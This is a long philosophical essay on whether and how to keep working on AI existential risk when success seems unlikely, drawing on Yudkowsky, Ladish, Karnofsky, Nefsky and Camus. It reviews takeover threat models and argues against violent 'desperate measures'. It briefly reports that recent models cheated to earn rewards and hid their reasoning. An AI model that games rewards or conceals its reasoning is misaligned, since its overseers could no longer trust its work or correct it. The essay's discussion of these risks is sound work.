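Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this don't stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they set it aside for the same reason. Suppose a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is

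0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%.

If the plan would give humanity a 50% chance of survival when all five assumptions hold and none otherwise, it raises the overall chance by 0.016 percentage points. But its author has stopped thinking about the assumptions, so she believes it offers a 50% chance. She might then turn down a modest project that would add 0.1 percentage points whether or not the assumptions hold, which is about six times as much.

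Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the assumptions are independent. If AI systems turn out to be much better natured than she fears, several assumptions might come true together, and if the five are either all true or all false, the chance stays at 20%. But to find out, she would have to ask how the assumptions are related, and people who think they have nothing to lose tend not to keep count of the assumptions they make.

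He also objected that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something went unexpectedly well and some people had kept track of their real situation and could take advantage of it. The lucky event is unlikely to be the one any given person had assumed, so it makes sense to prepare in ways that would help with many different surprises. In 2021 he wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine learning experiments without publishing the results, because he thought any favourable surprise might require such a team. A commenter in the discussion of Ladish's reply, described below, compared this kind of work to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

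Pessimists can still allow for the chance that they are wrong. In an earlier example, a researcher gave her gloomy model a 10% chance of being wrong, and most of the expected value of her work came from that possibility, but she kept the other 90% in her calculation. The people Yudkowsky was criticising leave out the 90% and also decide in advance what the error will be.

He would probably think her 10% too generous. When engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, he wrote, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. His rule of thumb was that in a field as untested as this one, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance, and one that seems certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance. Logic alone doesn't require anyone to accept this forecast of how difficult alignment is, and people who think alignment is easier have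 reason to use a smaller discount.

### What a substitute goal can get wrong

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways to keep working when failure seems nearly certain. People can change their psychology so that low odds no longer discourage them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can change their beliefs by persuading themselves that success is likely. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes. Changing the goal is supposed to do less damage than changing beliefs, because it can leave a person's picture of the world accurate, while one false belief can lead to others. For example, a researcher who talks herself into thinking her method will work may also start to trust the company that uses it.

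A new goal can still lead to bad decisions where it differs from the old one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this can happen with log odds. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. Another depends on a coin toss and gives a 1% chance on heads and a 0.1% chance on tails, or 0.55% overall. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the coin toss. But averaging its log odds across heads and tails gives the same score as a certain 0.32% chance, about two-thirds of a point below the first policy, so someone maximizing dignity points would choose the first policy even though it is more likely to end in extinction.

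They might also avoid finding things out. Someone who has adopted the second policy but hasn't seen the coin has a 0.55% chance. Looking at it would lower their score by 0.8 points on average without changing anyone's prospects.

Yudkowsky replied that over the long term people should care about the probability itself, and that log odds are a guide to short-term choices while the probability is very low and there will be more opportunities to raise it. He compared this to a gambler who expects to make many more bets. She should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because a loss would end the game. He also wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked closer to 50%, because effort changes the probability most there. This suggests that he does care about the probability, since someone who cared only about log odds would have had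 no reason to work harder during that period.

Chess players use a substitute goal of this kind when they count pieces. A beginner who can't see how to force checkmate usually does better by keeping more pieces than her opponent, but sometimes taking a pawn will lose her the game. Dignity points are useful in the same way, as long as people remember that they are only a rough guide to the real goal.

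### Playing to one's outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022), who also works on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name. He took his alternative, "play to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player's outs are the few unlikely draws that would still win a losing game.

Suppose a player in the card game Magic is far behind. She could use her cards to limit the damage, which would let her last a few more turns but almost never win. Or she could plan around drawing a card that would let her win if one other thing also went right. If she has a 10% chance of drawing the card and an independent 30% chance of the other thing going right, this plan wins 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time. She should choose it even if she loses sooner in the other 97% of games, because losing later in Magic is no better than losing sooner.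 The percentages come from a footnote in Bloom's *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), a review of the dispute by a member of LessWrong's staff.

Ladish wrote that he imagines a player in this position as careful and engaged. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient, peaceful but no longer fighting, and his first search results for the phrase were about assisted dying. He admitted that he knew of no outs for AI, so playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, by searching for alignment methods, finding talented researchers, or working on policies that would give everyone more time.

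Much of this disagreement is about words, as Ladish said. Bloom doubts that many people can stay motivated by a goal they think they will almost certainly miss. He suspects they would in practice aim to play to their outs as well as possible, which he calls "dignity points by another name".

The choice of words could still affect which plans people make. Magic players know which cards are left in their decks, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe don't know all the ways it might be prevented. Joe Collman, a commenter on Ladish's post, warned that someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. For example, buying time could count as an out, and some harmful ways of buying time look sensible if nobody else is going to find a solution. That pessimistic assumption can distort a plan as badly as a comforting one, and people can make it without stating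 it, by failing to ask what others might come up with.

Another commenter imagined 100 people with no shared leadership, each playing to their own outs and often working against each other. One might see the best chance in an international halt to AI development, and another in keeping a cautious company ahead of its rivals. The first would try to restrict that company's supply of computer chips while the second tried to increase it. If both partly succeeded, the company could end up too weak to lead without a halt becoming any more likely.

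A third objection is that some outs require too great a sacrifice. In Magic, any win is better than any loss, so the player can ignore everything except winning. Outside the game, people have other things to protect. A drastic measure might be justified if it raised the chance of survival by two percentage points but not if it raised it by 0.02 points, and a slogan about playing to one's outs makes it easy to skip weighing the benefit against the sacrifice.

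Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. A commenter replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Nobody knows the real ratio, but if one harmful plan undid ten good ones, the slogan would have to inspire ten good plans for every harmful one just to offset the harm. This worry helps explain why Yudkowsky, who wrote at length against unethical acts of desperation, chose a word as restrained as "dignity".

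Dignity may also be easier to judge than the odds. One of Ladish's commenters noted that two plans can both seem to give humanity no chance, even though one is plainly saner. Asking which is more dignified still gives a person a way to choose between them. The commenter added that this only works if dignity means doing sane things and caring about the outcome. Someone who takes it to mean not making a fuss would reject some of the plans most worth trying.

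### Whether a smaller goal weakens effort

The most popular early reply to Yudkowsky's post rejected the goal of helping humanity die with dignity. The commenter, AI_WAIFU, wrote that pursuing it felt like giving up, whatever the odds and the best course of action. They didn't think they would fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they wanted. They also didn't want to survive and then look back on having settled for less.

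Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more detailed case using the example of someone whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault. He thought this person should look for plans that get her out, while remembering that the attempt will probably fail. The alternative is to not get their hopes up and look for dignified plans, which would succeed if the door happened to be badly installed. Turner expected that looking for plans that get her out would produce better plans, including better dignified ones.

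He supported this with one of Yudkowsky's own older essays, about how easily people satisfy themselves that they have tried. Someone with a dollar left who wants to try to make a million can buy a lottery ticket and truthfully say they did their best, but someone who will accept nothing less than the million has to keep thinking. Turner feared that dignity points would likewise let researchers be satisfied with having tried.

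Bloom answered that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When his wife had cancer, he did many things because he didn't want to realize, if she died, that he hadn't tried something that might have helped. She survived. He wasn't sure whether this supported Yudkowsky's approach, Turner's or some third one. His experience does show that wanting to avoid regret can go with a determined effort to save someone.

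Turner and Yudkowsky disagree less about what people should do. Turner wrote partly to discourage people from responding to a ten-year forecast by going home to their families. He wanted the field to train researchers and build organisations that could make use of a breakthrough, even if no current line of research looked promising. He argued that good plans for a world that is probably doomed look a lot like good plans for a hopeful one. Yudkowsky also wanted people to build abilities they might need if an unexpected opportunity arose, though Turner complained that Yudkowsky gave newcomers little advice on how to start.

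They disagree mainly about which goal makes a person work hard and think honestly when success seems unlikely. The evidence is anecdotal and conflicting. One reader said the post had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment, because he could no longer assume that the experts would do it. Another agreed that this could happen but expected the post to strongly demotivate others. One commenter could not understand why so many people had upvoted it. The post later came second out of 168 in LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. But voters were judging how good or important each post was, so the result doesn't show that the post made anyone work harder.

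No single goal will probably suit everybody. Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and he advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. A commenter on Ladish's post suggested first taking in Yudkowsky's warnings about self-deception, then thinking about outs in daily work.

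### Whether survival takes a miracle

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, disputed the factual premise that had made a new goal seem necessary. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem gained no size or influence and made no surprising discoveries. If he is right, doubling the odds from 10% adds about eight percentage points, which people can recognize as progress without a special unit.

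His scenario starts with systems of roughly human ability. He thought it plausible that aligning these would be easy, but also plausible that it would be extremely hard. Training on human writing might give a model a good grasp of what its supervisors intend, and a little more training could then steer it towards doing that. Companies might also take fairly ordinary precautions, such as training some models to find dangers in others, or trying to provoke bad behaviour in order to correct it. They would have commercial reasons to do so even if they never thought about extinction.

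If that worked, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with the next stage. They might find an alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as models become more capable. They might produce a demonstration of danger clear enough to persuade governments to impose strict standards. Or they might become so good at finding and fixing security flaws that people could contain even very powerful systems.

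Yudkowsky could reply that this is another chain of comforting assumptions, but any one of the three later developments might be enough. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance. If humanity needed all three, the chance of getting them would be 0.8%. If it needs only one, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The first stage still has to go well, and if that has a 50% chance, the total falls to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who assign similar probabilities to each event can reach very different conclusions about survival if they disagree about which events humanity could do without.

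Karnofsky considered three main reasons to think his picture hopeless. AI systems might become vastly more capable than their supervisors too quickly for human-level systems to help. They might develop ambitious goals of their own even at human-level ability. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He thought each less than 50% likely. If any one of them would be enough to make the picture hopeless and they are independent, there is at least a 12.5% chance that none of them is true, which is consistent with his estimate.

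He also wrote that successful human efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, usually look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He expected companies and governments to handle AI badly, with fallible alignment methods and rules that people could get around. But a bed net with large holes may still protect the person under it from malaria. This comparison assumes that partial protection is worth something. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would find the holes, so the analogy is unlikely to persuade him.

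The two views recommend different work. Karnofsky thought people who expect to need a miracle tend to value only buying time for it to happen and supporting unusually brilliant people who might bring it about. He wanted those too, but also better security, workable standards, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that the first view appealed to people who would rather do research than deal with public relations. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether they are right about AI.

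Some of his reasons for hope have weakened since 2023. One was that the best models of the time had received very little training by trial and error, which can teach a model to deceive its supervisors, though he guessed that this would get worse. By November 2026 employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing models that cheated to earn rewards and sometimes hid their reasoning.

Karnofsky was still fairly hopeful in October 2025, when he was working at Anthropic. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if people stayed reckless. In the interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave a 50% chance that suddenly adding a million AI copies of a company's best researchers would lead to some kind of "godlike" intelligence within a year. That pace would leave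 human-level systems little time for the safety work his scenario depends on, although he had argued in 2023 that even a few months might be enough for them to do a lot.

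## What morality asks when failure is likely

If Karnofsky is right, people who work on AI risk have a fair chance of success and need no special reason to try. Anyone who finds Yudkowsky's forecast more convincing must decide whether they should still work on the problem. Under the expected-value argument, they should compare their small chance of making a difference with whatever else they could do. But people also have reasons to act that don't depend on success, such as living by their values, standing by those in danger, doing their share of a common task or keeping their self-respect. Some of these reasons support working to prevent a catastrophe, while others support only refusing to help cause one.

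### Doing one's best

In *A Way To Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien (2023) sees a frighteningly high chance that he will die before his child's twelfth birthday, and he expects that nothing he tries will prevent it. He says he is still okay, because to him, having done his best with what he had is a victory.

Sabien used to give similar advice to middle school students. A child who can't feel settled until her parents admit they treated her unfairly may wait forever if they are stubborn. She can choose to care about something she controls instead. Sabien can't control whether humanity survives, so he focuses on whether he really tries, which he can control. He would still find extinction a terrible loss, but he thinks judging himself by the result would make him erratic or depressed, and so less useful.

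Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a researcher earns dignity points only if she improves humanity's odds. Sabien's standard is easier to meet because it is about effort. Suppose a researcher works tirelessly for ten years on a method that a competent critic could have shown in a week to be useless. She has made an effort, though Sabien could answer that doing her best would have included looking for a critic. That seems right, but it means that anyone who lives by his standard must keep checking whether their work achieves anything, and may have to give it up if it doesn't.

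In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom (2025) asks how a good person lives when doom seems likely. He doesn't think a good person would retire to the countryside, because he isn't certain enough that humanity will fail. He mentions a 3% or 5% chance that it gets lucky. Bloom believes consequences determine what is virtuous, but human minds handle virtues more easily than calculations. His appeal to virtue is therefore partly a more usable form of the expected-value argument. If he became certain nothing could help, he would lose his main reason for thinking a good person keeps trying.

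Integrity is a clearer guide to what to refuse. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can take a job in chemical weapons research. If he turns it down, someone with fewer scruples will do the work, and the results will be at least as bad. Many people think George still has a strong moral reason to refuse.

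An engineer who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone is in much the same position as George when a company offers her a job building it. She has a reason to refuse even if the company will easily find someone else. Some employees have resigned on similar grounds. But in the story, George can't improve matters by accepting. If the engineer could make the company noticeably safer from the inside, she would have to weigh that against her reason to refuse.

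### Standing by people in danger

In Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947), Dr Rieux treats the victims of an epidemic in a sealed city. He admits that his victories never last and that the plague means endless defeat for him, but he doesn't see that as a reason to stop. He calls fighting the plague a matter of decency, which for him means doing his job. Rambert, a journalist trapped in the city by chance, arranges to escape and rejoin the woman he loves, but when he can finally leave, he stays because he would be ashamed to be happy on his own.

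Rieux, the doctor in Camus's *The Plague*, can help the people in front of him even when he can't stop the epidemic. He can ease a patient's pain or keep her family from catching the disease. An AI researcher usually can't help anyone this directly. If she spends years on a safety method and it fails, the people she wanted to protect have gained nothing from it.

An effort made out of solidarity isn't necessarily kind. The doctors in the novel try a new serum on a dying boy. He holds out longer than other patients but still dies, so they may only have prolonged his agony. They had good reason to try the serum because it might have saved him, and it does start to save people later in the epidemic. If it had had no chance of working, their sympathy for the boy would have been a reason not to give it to him.

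Nefsky uses an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why solidarity is not enough. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. Each pint gives each man only one extra drop, too little for him to notice. If the only reason to give the water were that it expresses concern, people could keep it and hold up a supportive banner instead. To explain why they should give the water, we need a reason to think that giving it helps.

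With AI risk, too, a person can express solidarity by attending a vigil, so solidarity alone doesn't require her to spend years on technical research or treaty negotiations. But it does give her a reason not to endanger the people she says she stands with. Rieux's friend Tarrou sets himself this minimum when he says that there are plagues and there are victims, and that people should try not to side with the plagues.

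### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks the pint of water can help even if it makes no difference to how any of the men feels. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions in her account. One person's act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time:

1. the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and
2. it might happen partly because enough of them do.

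Asker illustrates the limits of this with a sinking ship. The passengers are bailing water with buckets, but pumps that never fail will start just before it is too late. The passengers may empty the ship before then and so cause its rescue, but nobody's bucket helps, because the ship would have been saved anyway. Buckets wouldn't help on a ship that was certain to sink either. Nefsky calls such cases closed. A case is open if the outcome still depends on what people do.

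Whether work on AI risk can still help depends on why someone calls the problem unsolvable. If alignment is impossible in principle, alignment research can't help, but a campaign to stop anyone from building a superintelligence may. If people could solve the problem in time but probably won't, the outcome depends on how many of them act differently. If there is too little time, work to gain more time helps, and so does research if enough extra researchers could finish it sooner.

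This account may appeal to someone who can't take seriously a 2 in a million chance of being decisive. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of people who voted for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of office. They could think of their own ballot as small but real progress towards getting her elected, without imagining that it would decide the result.

But taking part in a good cause doesn't always help it. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each. One passer-by has $5, another has $10, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. Adding the quarter would make the third person a contributor in some sense, but $15.25 still buys only three bars, so Nefsky sees no moral reason to add it. A newcomer to AI safety should likewise ask whether the field can use what she has to offer.

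Nefsky's two conditions are also met whether the chance of success is 50% or one in a billion, so they can't show how much a person should give up. Asker argues that the account fails by standards Nefsky set for its rivals. One is that, in every case the account is meant to cover, the reason it gives should outweigh any minor pleasure or convenience. A career is a much bigger sacrifice than a pint of water, and to decide whether to make it, a person still has to estimate the odds and compare the alternatives.

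The account is more useful on rest. Nefsky thinks people have an imperfect duty in such cases, which means they must help enough of the time rather than at every opportunity. Someone who cares about the climate should often avoid flying, but no particular flight has to be wrong. Under the expected-value argument, researchers' only reason to rest was that they would work better afterwards. If their duty is imperfect, they can take a holiday for its own sake, provided they do enough over the years. Nefsky was writing about small, frequent choices, so her view doesn't settle how many years of work are enough.

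### Resistance for the sake of honour

In April 1943 Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. They did not expect to win or survive. In 2008 the philosopher Daniel Statman used their uprising to examine a common rule of self-defence, the success condition, which allows people to harm an attacker only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. The fighters seem to have done wrong under that rule, a conclusion Statman found shocking.

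His solution was that the victims are defending their honour as well as their lives, an argument Hereth (2022) quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors*. The aggressor threatens their honour by treating them as objects, and by resisting, they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. Even if they have no chance of saving their lives, they are certain to reaffirm their honour, so their resistance satisfies the success condition.

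Hereth also finds it startling to suppose that the fighters did wrong, but rejects the explanation that they were defending their honour. If the people in the ghetto who didn't fight lost their honour, they ought to have been ashamed, which is a repugnant thing to say about victims. If they didn't lose it, nobody needed to fight to keep it. Violence for the sake of honour would break a second rule of self-defence, that people may not harm an attacker when something less harmful would protect them just as well.

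I think resistance expresses a person's self-respect, even though people who don't resist keep theirs, and that this explains why so many people admire the uprising. But this doesn't answer Hereth's point about the second rule, because people can usually express self-respect without hurting anyone. Not everyone admires the uprising, either. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews objections from a number of rabbis, some on moral grounds.

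The argument justifies less when the danger is AI. The fighters had almost nothing to lose, since the alternative was a death camp, but a talented researcher could do many other worthwhile things. AI companies aren't trying to degrade the public, although people may reasonably feel insulted when a few firms risk everyone's lives without asking. Self-respect gives them a reason to object openly and refuse to take part, but much less reason to spend ten years on technical research that hardly anyone will notice.

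### Duty, vanity and other people's needs

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No single person can prevent an AI catastrophe, so no single person has a duty to. But people can do research, campaign or give money, and they might have a duty to do these.

Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets a higher bar. He argues that people have to contribute only when the prospect of helping to bring about the outcome is good enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent. Someone who raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 in a million might or might not meet that standard. If she doesn't, trying may still be admirable. We wouldn't blame a weak swimmer for staying ashore when he had a 1% chance of saving a drowning stranger, though we might admire him for going in.

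A less friendly objection is that people who act for the sake of integrity or self-respect care mainly about their own moral image. Sabien's standard invites this objection because he describes it as a matter of identity. One way to test the objection is to imagine a researcher who learns that she could reduce the risk more by taking a dull administrative job for which she will never get any credit. The objection is fair if she refuses because she wants to be someone who fought, but not if her concern for integrity leads her to take the job and so makes her more useful.

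Acting on her principles may also leave other people worse off. Like the donor in the earlier comparison, she could save about a hundred lives by taking a well-paid job and giving to charity. If she works on AI risk instead and her project never had any chance of helping, those people die so that she can feel she did her best. They have a claim on her too, and I don't think integrity, solidarity or self-respect can outweigh that claim by themselves. These reasons have more force when acting on them takes little away from other people, as when someone turns down a job building dangerous systems and finds other useful work.

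### The argument for desperate measures

If ordinary efforts will probably fail, someone might conclude that ordinary moral limits no longer apply. The argument goes like this:

1. Unless something changes, AI will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Research, persuasion and lawful protest won't prevent it.
3. An extreme act, such as fraud, sabotage or violence, might.
4. When everyone's life is at stake, even a small chance of preventing the catastrophe justifies an act that would otherwise be wrong.

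In 2022 Yudkowsky largely accepted the first two premises but rejected the conclusion, mainly because he disputed the third. He wrote that no extreme, unethical act would really save the world, and that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He compared people who think such an act would work to film villains whose grand schemes the audience can see will fail.

His pessimism supports this objection, because the more hopeless the situation is, the harder it is to believe that a single drastic act could fix it. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If two leading developers could gain so little time by withdrawing, an attack on one executive or building would gain even less.

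He also argued that such acts destroy trust. If people who fear AI lie whenever they think the stakes are high enough, nobody has a reason to believe their warnings, and they can't rely on one another. If an unexpected chance of survival appeared, they would have to win the cooperation of people they had deceived.

Damage is also much easier to do than good, as one of Ladish's commenters pointed out. Suppose an attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying extinction by a year, which would be worth 800,000 years of life, as with the campaign for a delay considered earlier. Suppose it also had a 1 in 100 chance of discrediting campaigners so badly that the probability of a treaty that would save everyone fell from 5% to 4%. If the 8 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, the expected loss would be

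1/100 × 1/100 × 8,000,000,000 × 40 = 32 million years of life,

or 40 times the gain. The figures are invented, but someone who accepted the rest of them would have to believe that the chance of such a backlash was below 1 in 4,000 before the attack even broke even. A desperate person is badly placed to judge that.

These replies would not stop someone convinced he had found an act that would work. Yudkowsky said he mostly expected to "play nice" because no other option would be worth taking, and asked readers not to treat this as a promise. A firmer reply has to challenge the fourth premise. The people an attacker would hurt have a claim not to be harmed, and a poor chance of success makes harming them harder to justify.

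Just war theorists treat poor odds in a similar way. According to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars*, one school forbids even a defensive war that is unlikely to succeed. The other treats the odds as a prudential concern that the need for self-defence can override. The article argues that Ukraine's resistance to Russia shows why we need to rethink what counts as success. Neither school holds that a low chance of winning justifies doing more harm.

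An attacker also can't use Statman's argument to say that he is defending his honour, because he could do that by marching, resigning or speaking out. And his victims would include people who aren't aggressors by any account, such as an executive's family and neighbours.

Desperation can loosen people's standards in less dramatic ways. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, argues that much current safety work treats AI models with hostility, and asks researchers to keep their word to the models. People disagree about whether a model can be wronged, but researchers have a reason to be honest with models either way, because they may someday need a model to believe them.

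### Hunger strikes and an attack

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted the company to commit publicly to halting development of its most advanced models if its rivals did the same. The Verge reported that Trazzi stopped after a week because of his health. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

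A hunger strike is drastic, but the person who chooses it bears the physical harm. The London demand also rested on the view that the outcome was still open, since a promise to stop if others stop could help competitors leave a race that none can safely leave alone. A banner would have shown concern much more safely, so the case for risking one's health depends on whether a strike persuades people whom a banner wouldn't.

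On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

Authorities say he had written a document opposing AI. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him as allegedly writing that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". In online posts quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, he called AI development "a race to the grave" and wrote that it was "time to actually act". This reasoning is close to the desperate argument, but it may not fully explain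 his alleged actions. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance in July.

Safety and protest groups condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the AI race, also condemned it and that both said the suspect had never been a member. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that, according to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged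 as ambiguous.

Some people gave practical reasons against violence. The AI researcher David Krueger said attacks would backfire, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Soares warned that killing for a cause makes leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. An anonymous critic, Accelerate Harder, objected that people worried about extinction condemn violence mainly on the grounds that it doesn't work, which is different from simply not wanting it.

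That criticism is fair for anyone whose only objection to violence is that it backfires. It doesn't fit PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which says that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. People who believe violence is wrong can also point out that it backfires. Someone who has decided that the stakes override morality may listen only to the practical argument.

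The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the predictable result of an ideology that forecasts certain extinction. He also described the suspect as a PauseAI member, which the group denies. One case can't show how often such forecasts lead to violence, and most people who hear them never attack anyone. But the people making the forecasts have reason to take some care even if Tan's charge is wrong in general.

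Fear of extinction is only one source of hostility to the industry. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. Ellis and her colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees over what he said was a theft. Experts cited in Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) partly blame the technology's promoters, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

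Promoters who say nobody can stop AI and pessimists who say nobody can survive it both encourage the belief that ordinary politics is useless, which is the second premise of the desperate argument. People who expect a catastrophe can't honestly stop warning about it, but they can say how uncertain they are, and very few of them think failure is certain.

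## Hope, resolve and honest belief

A hypothetical researcher, Ruth, puts humanity's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 3%. She has worked on alignment for six years and badly wants to succeed, but expects to fail. A friend tells her that nobody can really try for something they don't expect to get, so she must either be more confident than she admits or not really be trying.

The friend is wrong about many ordinary cases. A goalkeeper facing a penalty knows he will probably let it in, and he still dives at full stretch. But a penalty is over in a moment, and Ruth has to keep going for years. She needs a state of mind that lets her do that without lying to herself about the odds.

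Someone working on AI risk who doesn't think success is likely isn't an optimist, but she can still be guilty of wishful thinking. An example would be saying 3% when the evidence supported 1%, because she couldn't bear the lower figure. She might simply have resolve, a settled decision to keep working, which could come from a sense of duty without any thought of winning. She has hope if she wants success, thinks it possible and lets that possibility influence what she does. If she still wanted success but no longer let the possibility guide her, she would be in despair.

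Camus admired resolve without hope. His model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. Camus thought Sisyphus could be happy because he saw his situation clearly and expected nothing better. But it makes no difference how well Sisyphus pushes. Resolve may get Ruth to her desk, but she then has to choose between experiments, and she can't choose sensibly without thinking about how success might come about.

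### Two people with the same odds

Ruth's colleague Owen also says 3% and wants humanity to survive as much as she does, but he despairs while she hopes. On the standard philosophical account, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. Most versions set no minimum probability, so 3% is enough. But Owen meets both conditions too, so philosophers have looked for a third condition that someone like Owen doesn't meet.

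Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, proposes that hope also requires mental imagery. A fan of the singer Lana Del Rey might want her to perform nearby and think it possible, but if the idea hardly ever crosses his mind, he isn't hoping for it. Ruth does picture success, and Bovens thinks this can give her a rest from her worries, strengthen her motivation and lead her to look for ways to achieve it. It can also change what she wants. He describes a journalist who dreams of a Pulitzer Prize until she realises that she mainly wants recognition, or to be useful, and that neither requires a prize. Ruth might similarly find that she cares less about solving alignment than about people keeping control of their future, which a treaty could also secure.

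But Owen may picture the same future every night, and that may be why he is so miserable. The philosopher Andrew Chignell therefore looks at how people direct their attention. In his view, Ruth and Owen can agree on the probability of success, but Ruth dwells on success as something that could happen, while Owen dwells on how unlikely it is.

Ariel Meirav thinks the difference lies in how they see whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, God or other people. Perhaps Ruth believes that the people running AI companies might do the right thing under pressure, and Owen doesn't. Meirav's account suits AI risk well, because so much depends on a few companies and governments. But people also hope when they think badly of those in power, as when a dissident hopes that a thoroughly corrupt regime will fall.

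*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) compares hope to the precautions people take when they hire a builder. A homeowner who has agreed a price of $100,000 may believe that figure and still plan on the supposition that the work will cost $110,000, because an overrun would be so damaging. Philip Pettit thinks hopeful people also act on a supposition, that success is certain or has a good chance, to avoid losing heart. Someone who finds a 10% chance depressing may stop trying and so make it smaller. By acting as if the odds were better, she gives success "the 10 percent chance it really has". The supposition also keeps her steady when the news is good one week and bad the next.

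Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because Ruth can openly say what she is doing and why. That also separates her from people who assume their own plan will work and then lose track of the assumption. But if she relied on the supposition when choosing what to work on, she could still turn down a better project, as they do. It is safer to use it only for getting through a discouraging afternoon.

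Pettit also allows a hopeful person to ask her friends not to recite all the evidence against what she hopes for. A patient can reasonably ask for that, and Ruth can ask it of her friends at dinner. But she can't ask it of her colleagues, because her job is to find out how AI systems go wrong.

Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people usually think the real odds are good enough to justify trying, and don't see themselves as acting as if the odds were better. In *Despair*, Milona and Stockdale retell her example of two cancer patients who join an early trial of a drug with about a 1% chance of curing them. Bess calls that 1% her lifeline. Alan has joined to help future patients and thinks his own chance of a cure is too small to deserve any thought. Both have the figure right, but only Bess treats it as permission to act on her wish to be cured, plan around it and daydream about it.

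Martin's account fits Ruth best, because it lets her hope without also holding a second, more optimistic estimate. She thinks a 3% chance is enough to justify looking for a way to succeed. The account also explains why Owen still comes to work. He may do it for the salary, or out of loyalty to the team, much as Alan takes the drug for the sake of other patients. Since Ruth and Owen both come to work, a manager could not tell from their attendance which of them had despaired.

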